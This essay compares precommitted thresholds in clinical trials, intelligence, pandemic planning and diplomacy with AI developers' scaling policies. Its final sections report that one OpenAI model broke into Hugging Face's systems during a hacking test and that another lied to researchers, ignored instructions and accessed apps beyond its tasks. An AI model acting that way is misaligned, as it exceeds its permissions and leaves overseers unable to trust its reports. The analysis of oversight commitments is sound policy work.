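Preparation seems to have mattered a great deal. Scientists had proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals destroy ozone, and governments had signed a framework convention two months before the discovery of the ozone hole was published. They could therefore add binding limits to an existing agreement. If they had started from nothing in 1985, the same discovery might have led to years of talks about procedure.

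Three Mile Island, the only close call in the table, produced no treaty, but it did change American practice. The nuclear industry set up an institute whose inspectors visited plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators copied this model for an international association. A close call can therefore help indirectly, by leading people to build something that others adopt after a worse event.

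The table cannot show which conditions are necessary. The usual candidates are an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, favourable politics and a ready solution. Each can be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations, and the table has only five cases. The cases are also famous and well documented, and anyone judging whether the politics were "favourable" already knows the outcome. Fukushima had a clear cause and the same international agency as Chernobyl, but it led only to voluntary measures. Clear attribution and a ready policy are also among the eight conditions for a useful AI warning shot, but cases like these only modestly support them.

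### Biological incidents and binding rules

Klycheva, James and colleagues, in *OSINT BioGovernance Tool*, traced how far 21 biosecurity events from 1967 to 2026 had progressed through six stages: the incident, recognition that it points to a wider problem, an institution taking it up, recommendations from that institution, binding rules, and lasting enforcement. Most of the events stalled at the third stage, with an investigation or a meeting of experts but no binding rule. Klycheva and colleagues conclude that detection is no longer the main problem, and that institutions fail to act on what they detect.

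This is plausible, but the sample is weak evidence for it. The team built the database from public sources over a hackathon weekend, chose events that fit its definition of a warning shot, and had little expertise in biosecurity. It used the AI model Claude to generate cases and help estimate scores, which team members then checked. Public sources are unlikely to include incidents that nobody recognised or that a government kept secret. A list made in 1994, for example, would have missed Aum Shinrikyo's early attacks. A collection like this will therefore make recognition look more common than it is.

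The coding is also debatable. Klycheva and colleagues place the 1967 outbreak of Marburg virus among European laboratory workers at the third stage, although they record that it led to stronger import regulations, which are usually binding. The event seems to have scored low because it did not lead to a binding global framework, which is a much harder test.

At least one biological close call led to a binding rule quite quickly. In 1995, police in Ohio found plague bacteria in the car of a man with links to white supremacists. Nobody had fallen ill, and possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The following year, Congress ordered controls on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens between laboratories. The new rules addressed the gap he had exposed, but a laboratory that already held such pathogens and did not transfer them could still keep them without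 registering.

Congress closed that second gap only after somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators in September and October 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. A 2002 law required laboratories to register if they merely possessed the listed pathogens, and the government began checking the backgrounds of people with access to them. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments. Annual spending on civilian biodefence rose from several hundred million dollars before the attacks to several billion.

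This supports Noah Smith's view that institutions take a danger seriously once a small version of it has happened. But the first anthrax letters went out a week after the attacks of September 11, when Congress was ready to pay for almost any defence against terrorism, and some of its members were among the targets. The Rajneeshees' earlier attack in Oregon led to no similar response. It would be a mistake to expect one after a plot that came in an ordinary year and killed nobody.

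The government also chose its response long before it knew who was responsible. Many officials first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider, and the government had spent part of the new money on building more laboratories and giving more scientists access to dangerous pathogens. After an AI-assisted plot, governments might similarly choose a policy before anyone knew how much the AI had helped.

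## How thresholds fixed in advance have fared in other fields

Congress chose its response to the anthrax letters before anyone knew who had sent them. A threshold fixed in advance should make such improvisation unnecessary. Medical researchers routinely set such thresholds and mostly stick to them. Israeli intelligence, the World Health Organization and President Obama also had thresholds in advance, but each ran into a different problem.

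### Stopping rules in clinical trials

A clinical trial usually assigns patients to different treatments at random and compares how the patients do. Results arrive over months or years, and researchers have good reasons to look at them before the trial ends. If one treatment is already clearly better, they should not keep giving patients the other. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* says that stopping may then be an ethical imperative, and that it also gets the better treatment to other patients sooner.

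Looking at a trial's results early can increase the risk of a false positive, though. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if two equally good treatments would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. That 5 per cent applies to a single look. Researchers who look repeatedly, and stop at the first significant result, are more likely to be misled by chance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that the rate of false positives rises to 8 per cent with two looks, 14 per cent with five and 37 per cent with a hundred. With unlimited looks, the rate would approach 100 per cent.

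Five independent experiments would have a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The rate for five looks at one trial is somewhat lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's version uses the same stricter level every time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, named after the two statisticians who proposed it, starts out extremely strict and relaxes as patients accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out both rules. They use a number called z, which is the difference between the treatments divided by its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically throws the result off. Under O'Brien–Fleming, researchers stop at look k out of a planned K if z, ignoring its sign, reaches

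c × √(K ÷ k)

where c is a constant chosen to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. For five looks c is about 2.04, so z has to reach 4.56 at the first look but only 2.04 at the last. A single test would require 1.96. Expressed as significance levels, the rules for five equally spaced looks are:

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
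| 2 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.58% | 4.1% |
| False positives overall | 14% | 5% | 5% |

A strict threshold early in a trial makes sense because results from a few patients vary widely, so only an overwhelming difference should end the trial. Correcting for early looks also takes few extra patients. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of kidney treatment in intensive care, raised the number of patients from 546 to 560 to allow for two early looks.

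Pocock tried his own rule on a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look at the data, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, a difference significant at about the 3.9 per cent level. That result would pass a single test at 5 per cent and narrowly pass the O'Brien–Fleming rule, but it would fail Pocock's. Both rules are respectable, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the data could have picked the answer they preferred.

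A doubter who asks whether each new AI incident is the alarming one has the same problem as the researcher who keeps checking the data. Given enough incidents, one will probably look alarming even if the danger is small. Updating with likelihood ratios avoids this, but only if the doubter also counts the incidents and quiet months that are evidence against the danger.

Medicine was slow to adopt these rules. Pocock surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials in the 1970s and found that 33 had already looked at interim results. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. He also warned that doctors who keep seeing interim results may behave differently. For example, a doctor might hesitate to enrol patients once one treatment seems to be doing worse.

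Interim results from large trials now commonly go to an independent monitoring board, made up mainly of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. The board sees which group is doing better, while the investigators and patients do not, and advises the sponsor whether to continue. This keeps the decision away from people who have spent years hoping the treatment works. The board can also weigh harms that no single statistical test covers.

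One trial in the Women's Health Initiative, a very large American study, randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either a placebo or a combination of two hormones, oestrogen and progestin, which many doctors believed would prevent heart disease. The planners decided in advance that the trial should stop if breast cancer, the harm they most feared, crossed a set boundary and an overall index of benefits and harms also pointed towards harm. In 2000 and 2001 the investigators told participants about a small increase in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but the trial continued because the overall balance was still uncertain. In May 2002 both conditions were met, and the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping. Participants stopped taking the pills that July, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

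The rule was followed even though the increase in risk was small for any one woman, at about eight extra cases of breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women taking the hormones. Researchers still argue about what the result means for younger women, since the average participant was 63 when she joined. The boundary settled whether to continue the trial, which was its only purpose.

Even in medical trials, people sometimes act when no boundary has been reached. A companion trial tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy. By early 2004 it had reached no boundary and the board's members disagreed about whether to stop, but the National Institutes of Health ended the treatment, mainly because of an increased risk of stroke. A stopping rule in medicine is a strong default, but the people responsible can depart from it if they give their reasons.

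### Israeli intelligence in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, and took its army by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had been relying on a theory known as "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure, the theory was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt.

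This gave analysts a convenient indicator, because they could count aircraft. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts that the analysts concluded war was not imminent because Egypt had not upgraded its air force.

The theory was reasonable when analysts adopted it, since Egypt's leaders had wanted long-range aircraft before fighting. Shalom (2024) quotes Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, telling the government in April 1973 that Egypt knew it was weaker and was very unlikely to open fire in May. The army raised its readiness that spring anyway, at some expense. No war came, which seemed to confirm the theory and Zeira's judgement and made the precautions look wasteful.

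By then, however, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had decided to fight without the aircraft that the analysts were watching for. He planned a limited war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the other side. Egypt already had ground-based anti-aircraft missiles that could protect the army there.

Plenty of other evidence pointed to war. Egyptian and Syrian forces had gathered at the front lines in unprecedented numbers. The intelligence branch explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as a defensive deployment. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant in the Southern Command gave documents describing Egypt's preparations to his superior. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that another officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. On 5 October the branch began to lose confidence in its view,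 but its summary still put the probability of war at "low" or even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning Zeira told the army that war would begin at six that evening, but it began at two in the afternoon.

By making war seem unlikely from the start, the theory could leave an analyst with a low estimate even after strong evidence. Suppose two independent reports arrive, each ten times as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. An analyst who starts at 5 per cent should end up at about 84 per cent. One who starts at 0.1 per cent reaches only 9 per cent, and one who considers war impossible without the aircraft stays at zero however many reports arrive. The theory also made the reports seem weaker as evidence. Egypt had held similar exercises before, so anyone who already believed the movements were an exercise could treat them as almost no evidence of war.

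The branch was the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defence minister and the cabinet all received a single assessment, and nobody outside the branch was in a position to object to it. Zeira had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had relied on Zeira's word so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with regular forces alone.

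Calling up the reserves was expensive because it took a large part of the workforce out of civilian jobs. The commission thought the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week and a large one by 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. He could have done this without first giving up the conception.

Doubters make the analysts' mistake if they assume AI can't be dangerous until a plot has been foiled. "I will worry more if the police stop an attack" is a sensible threshold, but it is easily confused with "there is nothing to worry about until they do", which gives doubters a reason to ignore every other warning.

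### The pandemic phases of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) had been preparing for an influenza pandemic for ten years when a new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Its plan had six phases. Phase 4 required officials to verify that a new virus could spread between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's regions, and Phase 6, a pandemic, also required them in a second region. The director-general, Margaret Chan, decided when to change phase, with advice from a committee of outside experts.

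None of these criteria measured how ill the virus made people. The planners had been thinking mainly about H5N1 bird flu, which is so often fatal that they could more or less assume severity. Spread was a sensible trigger for that virus, and Panjabi's team later used it too. With H1N1, officials could see that the virus was spreading but did not know how deadly it was.

Chan declared Phase 4 on 27 April, Phase 5 two days later and Phase 6 on 11 June. She described the pandemic as moderate and said that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully. But declaring Phase 6 triggered some governments' advance contracts for vaccines. By the time vaccine was plentiful months later, public concern had faded in some countries, and they were left with unused doses.

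The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) accused WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the danger, and blamed health authorities' decisions for wasting large sums of public money. It also raised concerns about drug companies' influence and criticised WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret. IP-Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010) reports that 60 of the 62 members who voted supported the resolution.

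Part of the dispute was about whether WHO had changed its threshold. For six years its website had described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, WHO removed the phrase without announcing the change. Doshi, in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, finds each side partly right. WHO had never written a formal definition of pandemic influenza, so it could not have changed one. It had defined only the phases, and the deleted phrase was not part of those definitions. But the criteria had changed between the 2005 and 2009 plans. H1N1 would not have qualified under the older plan because it was not a new subtype of the virus.

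An independent committee's review of the episode, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. It concluded that WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until spread in several regions was undeniable, and argued that critics should judge WHO by what people knew at the time. Among 899 hospital patients in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill and 41 per cent of those died.

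This is a good defence of WHO's motives and early alarm, but a weaker one of the phases' design. Experts whom WHO consulted in 2008 had discussed how to measure severity and foreseen most of the difficulties, such as missing data and differences between countries. WHO decided that an index fixed in advance would be unworkable. That may have been true, but governments still had to decide how much vaccine to buy, and the clearest official signal they had was a number that did not measure severity. The committee also criticised the plan for having "more stages than differentiated responses".

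Medical Xpress (2013) reports that WHO has since replaced the six phases with four simpler ones, and WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* tells countries to base their response on actual severity, judged by their own risk assessments. Under health regulations that took effect in September 2025, WHO can declare a "pandemic emergency". According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), the conditions include both a threat to health systems' capacity and a threat of spread across borders. These conditions are closer to what people care about, but applying them will take more judgement than counting countries with outbreaks.

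### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked President Obama whether he might use the US military in Syria, if only to keep its chemical weapons safe during the civil war. Obama answered that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said, "That would change my calculus," and warned of "enormous consequences" (The White House, 2012).

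Obama had loosely described the event that would cross his red line, but not how the United States would respond. Journalists linked it to intervention. *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) called it a red line "for U.S. military intervention", and *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria* (Klapper, 2012) similarly described the point at which the government could feel forced to intervene. However, the Arms Control Association reported that the military's initial planning covered operations to secure the weapons if the Syrian government collapsed, which is a different task from punishing a government that had used them and was still in power.

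The first problem was the threshold's vague quantity, "a whole bunch". By June 2013 US officials had concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people. It was hard to say whether this was enough to cross the threshold. The US government responded by promising more support to the Syrian opposition.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The US government put the dead at 1,429, though other counts were lower. The attack crossed the red line on any reasonable reading. Obama decided to order air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August he announced that he would first ask Congress for approval. Congress looked likely to refuse. A few days later, in an answer transcribed in Legal Insurrection's *Two Red Lines* (2013), he said, "I didn't set a red line.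 The world set a red line." He meant that nearly every government had signed a treaty against chemical weapons. That was true, but the treaty did not commit the United States to respond with force, and his own earlier statement had created the expectation that it might.

The strikes never happened. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, Syria joined the treaty, and by the middle of 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

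Obama's defenders argue that this removed far more chemical weapons than air strikes would have. His critics reply that he had taught other governments to discount American threats. Both claims could be true. The line failed as a deterrent when Syria crossed it, but it worked better as a reason to act, since Syria probably would not have surrendered the stockpile without the threat of an attack. But the surrender was incomplete. Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017, and President Trump ordered a missile strike within days.

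A red line also differs from a stopping rule because those it is aimed at can know about it and adjust their behaviour. A government can use chemical weapons in small amounts to see how others respond, whereas a tumour's growth is unaffected by where a trial sets its statistical boundary.

### What separates the lines that held

| | Measurement | Earlier use | Judge | Cost of acting | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
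| Clinical trials | Counts of what happened to patients | Routine | An independent board advises the sponsor | Low, since every trial ends eventually | Allowed, under rules written beforehand |
| Israel, 1973 | Aircraft were countable but were the wrong thing to count | Regular assessments, rarely tested by a war | The branch that held the theory | High: calling up the reserves | Possible, but analysts did not do it |
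| WHO, 2009 | Clear for spread, poor for severity | None for the 2009 plan | The director-general, with advisers whose names were secret | High for governments that bought vaccines | Between outbreaks, plus an unannounced edit during one |
| Syria, 2012–13 | "A whole bunch" | None | The president who would have to act | High: a military attack | No written rule to revise |

Clinical trials have every advantage in the table, so simply comparing the fields cannot show which advantage matters most. We can learn a little more from the details of each case.

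Clear measurement is not enough, since officials could apply WHO's criteria without much difficulty and the result still caused an uproar. A good indicator also has to track whatever justifies the response. In 2009 that was how many people would become seriously ill, which depends on both spread and severity. Counting aircraft failed for a related reason, since it measured Egypt's ability to fight a different kind of war from the one it chose.

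Frequent use helps because people discover a bad rule while the stakes are modest. Researchers have run so many trials that they know how often each stopping rule misleads them. WHO published its 2009 plan in the same month that the virus appeared, so the plan's first real test was a pandemic. WHO has had more practice at declaring emergencies since then, and *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) notes that it declared two mpox emergencies within two years. But practice teaches little if people interpret the rule differently each time. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) examined 101 statements by WHO's emergency committees and called for a standard interpretation of the criteria. In Israel, practice did harm because the quiet spring of 1973 made a bad theory look reliable.

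An independent judge matters most when acting has serious downsides. Obama had to decide both whether Syria had crossed the line and whether to start a military operation that Congress and much of the public opposed, so he had a strong reason to reinterpret what he had said. Zeira faced no such decision, but he had a theory and a promise to defend. After the 1973 war, Israel encouraged other agencies to make their own assessments, and military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view. People also need to be able to see that the judge is independent. The review found nothing improper in WHO's decisions, but the secrecy about its advisers had already made people suspicious.

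The burden of the response may explain more than any other condition whether people act on a threshold, although four cases cannot prove it. Ending a trial a few years early disappoints its sponsor, but everyone involved agreed to that possibility when they joined. Nobody in 2012 had agreed to air strikes on Syria, so Obama later had to make the case for them from scratch, with his red line as one more reason in favour.

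If people can revise indicators after fixing them, they can change them to suit the result they want. Medicine deals with this by also fixing the rules for revision in advance. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers can change the number and timing of their looks at the data during a trial, provided they specified beforehand how they would spread the permitted 5 per cent chance of a false positive across those looks. This lets them adapt to slow recruitment without making a favourable result easier to get. WHO's edit to its website may well have made the page more accurate, but it looked like cheating because it came in the middle of the event and without explanation. The Israeli analysts made the opposite mistake and kept an indicator that Sadat's decision had made obsolete.

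A foiled biological plot meets several of these conditions poorly, because such plots will be rare, which leaves no chance to practise, and people will argue about how close one came to succeeding. A government that has tied expensive measures to such a plot may hesitate to carry them out, as Obama did in 2013 after the chemical attack in Syria. Someone who privately doubts the risk can follow through more easily, because raising their estimate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent risks nothing except perhaps embarrassment. Capability thresholds are more like clinical trials, since developers test their models many times a year and can find out fairly quickly when a test has stopped being useful.

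These four cases may make thresholds outside medicine look worse than they are. The three failures are famous because a war, a pandemic and a chemical attack followed. Panjabi's bird flu tripwire worked in 2023, but hardly anyone heard about it.

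## Whether AI developers and forecasters keep to their thresholds

An AI company that sets a capability threshold usually designs the test, runs it on its own model, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and then carries out whatever it promised at its own expense. In a clinical trial, an independent board does part of that work, and the sponsor loses fairly little by stopping. An AI company that stops may lose customers and staff to a rival that continues. The commitment problem is the difficulty of keeping to a threshold once acting on it would hurt whoever set it.

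Economists explain broken commitments by time inconsistency, which means that the plan that seemed best at first no longer seems best when it is time to act. A government may sincerely vow never to pay ransoms because the vow discourages kidnappers, but once someone is taken hostage, paying may seem better than refusing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promise to pause earns an AI company $3 billion in trust from customers, staff and governments. The company sees a one in five chance that it will ever have to pause, which would cost $10 billion. The promise is worth making because its expected cost is only $2 billion. But once a model crosses the threshold, the company has already had most of the benefit. Pausing would cost it $10 billion, while carrying on might do $4 billion of damage to its reputation, so carrying on looks better. Anyone who could foresee this should not have trusted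 the promise. It becomes credible only if breaking it would cost more than $10 billion, or if keeping it would cost less than $4 billion, perhaps because rivals have to pause too.

The tests can also get worse once a company's plans depend on them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. A hospital with a target for waiting times, for example, can shorten its list by adding patients more slowly. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe a similar incentive at Anthropic. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to do so. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

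### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required a model that reached a given level of capability to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safety work falls behind.

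Anthropic's promise to pause originally let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second version of its policy widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, but the clause was in a footnote and many readers thought the pause was binding.

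Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy that October and admitted several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its public version log. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area could not establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that none of this had added much risk. It deserves credit for publishing the list, since hardly anyone outside would have noticed a three-day delay. But it responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

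A more important test of the policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards. These included filters on requests and answers and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic applied these safeguards only because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a threshold when the result is uncertain, because Anthropic had an easy excuse to wait for a clearer result. It is weaker evidence that a company will keep expensive promises, because Anthropic (2026) reports that it could put these safeguards in place on its own and at a reasonable cost, and doubts that this will remain true at higher levels.

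Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet about a week before the release. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The new version may have been more realistic about what a company can defend itself against, but the same limits presumably existed when Anthropic wrote the stricter one.

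In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly hadn't happened. Its models passed nearly every quick biology test, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

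Anthropic also cited the difficulty of keeping the promise. It said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, also blamed "heightened competition".

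The rewrite left every existing safeguard in place. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. The next level of security, meant to stop states from stealing a model, became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a commitment. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, including some that it uses only internally. It also began to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable.

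Another change in version 3.0 received less attention than the pause but better illustrates the commitment problem. The old policy set a threshold at models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already done much of the work the old rule would have required by publishing a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the new policy no longer obliged it to do so.

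Three smaller revisions followed that spring. The second revision in April let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose Anthropic's board, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. On 26 May Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell just short of the threshold. Whether the policy held depends on whether the model would also have fallen short under the old wording.

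### OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI (2023) set out its first thresholds in December of that year. It would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop a model further only if that score was high or lower. An internal advisory group made recommendations but could not block anything. The company's leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

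The plan also included safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how well the company's procedures would withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". The drills were a sensible precaution against time inconsistency because they let people practise an expensive decision before they have to make it.

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, mainly changing how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it promised to test the model again with safeguards in place and score it. Under the 2025 version, its advisers judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune (2025) made the revision sound larger than it was by contrasting OpenAI's old refusal to release anything above medium risk with its new willingness to release high-risk models once it had taken appropriate steps. The old limit applied to the score after safeguards, so a very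 capable model with good enough filters could have passed under either version.

Fortune reported that OpenAI might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covering this case allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

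The company weakened its written commitment to outside checks. In the 2023 version, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. In 2025 it promised outside testing of a model when it thought the model warranted this and when such testing was "available and feasible".

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. Its recent models had already reached medium risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so reaching the next level would have restricted their release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now tracks only risks that meet five criteria and will handle persuasion through its usage rules. The criteria are reasonable, and persuasion fits poorly in a framework about thousands of deaths or hundreds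 of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same document that dropped the category.

The 2025 version was tougher in one respect. If a model reached the critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a critical standard. The company expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

OpenAI had to apply the rule in August 2026. It was already dealing with an incident in which one of its unreleased models, during a test of hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then a different model, Astra, did better than expected in tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and that it was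 pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in the company's latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all training in which its stronger models used tools, and estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

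OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the critical threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

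Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how strictly one reads it. The company paused some work, accepted delays and built real protections, but it continued smaller-scale training under the new controls and decided for itself when they were good enough. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model, and other filters could catch some of the rest. The framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI announced this score without one, so readers can see that the safeguards improved a lot but can't tell whether they reached a level fixed in advance.

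We also can't tell how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI dates the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident, so the company may have slowed down more because of an actual failure than because of the test results. This gives some support to the view that institutions act only after something goes wrong.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

Later in September, OpenAI did hold back a model for failing to meet a safety standard. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet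 the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

This is the clearest case so far of a leading company giving up a finished product because of its own safety standard. It is evidence against the view that companies will always drop their standards to meet a launch date.

But the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was obedient, popular and dangerous. OpenAI had less to lose commercially than it might have, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and already had a strong model to sell. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The fault also made GPT-6.1 Astra a bad product, since customers would have hated an agent that lies about its work and opens apps without permission. A model that helps with biological weapons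 could be a very good product for everyone else, because it does what its user asks.

It is hard for outsiders to check whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests that a company might show "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception in a model, but gives no figure. If the next model deceives researchers half as often, outsiders will not know whether that is low enough.

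### Learning from evidence or moving the line

People who defend these revisions argue that a new kind of policy is bound to contain mistakes, and that companies should correct them. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options once it believed it could not meet its future commitments alone. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the exception, or drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers. They prefer the third option, and think the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each new model added little risk. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

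The opposing view is that a promise to make a sacrifice is useful only if it is kept when the sacrifice is required. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Williams and Freund accept part of this criticism. They think a pause would have sent a credible signal of danger, and that a report that admits unacceptable risk but justifies a release would not get the same reaction.

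Both sides can be right about the same revision. Much of what Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026 was that rivals and governments had not followed its lead. This is a good reason to think that a pause by one company would be a greater burden and achieve less than it had hoped, but not that the models are less dangerous. People should worry when a company revises a promise because keeping it would be a burden, even if the company had no better choice, but a revision based on evidence about the danger should reassure them.

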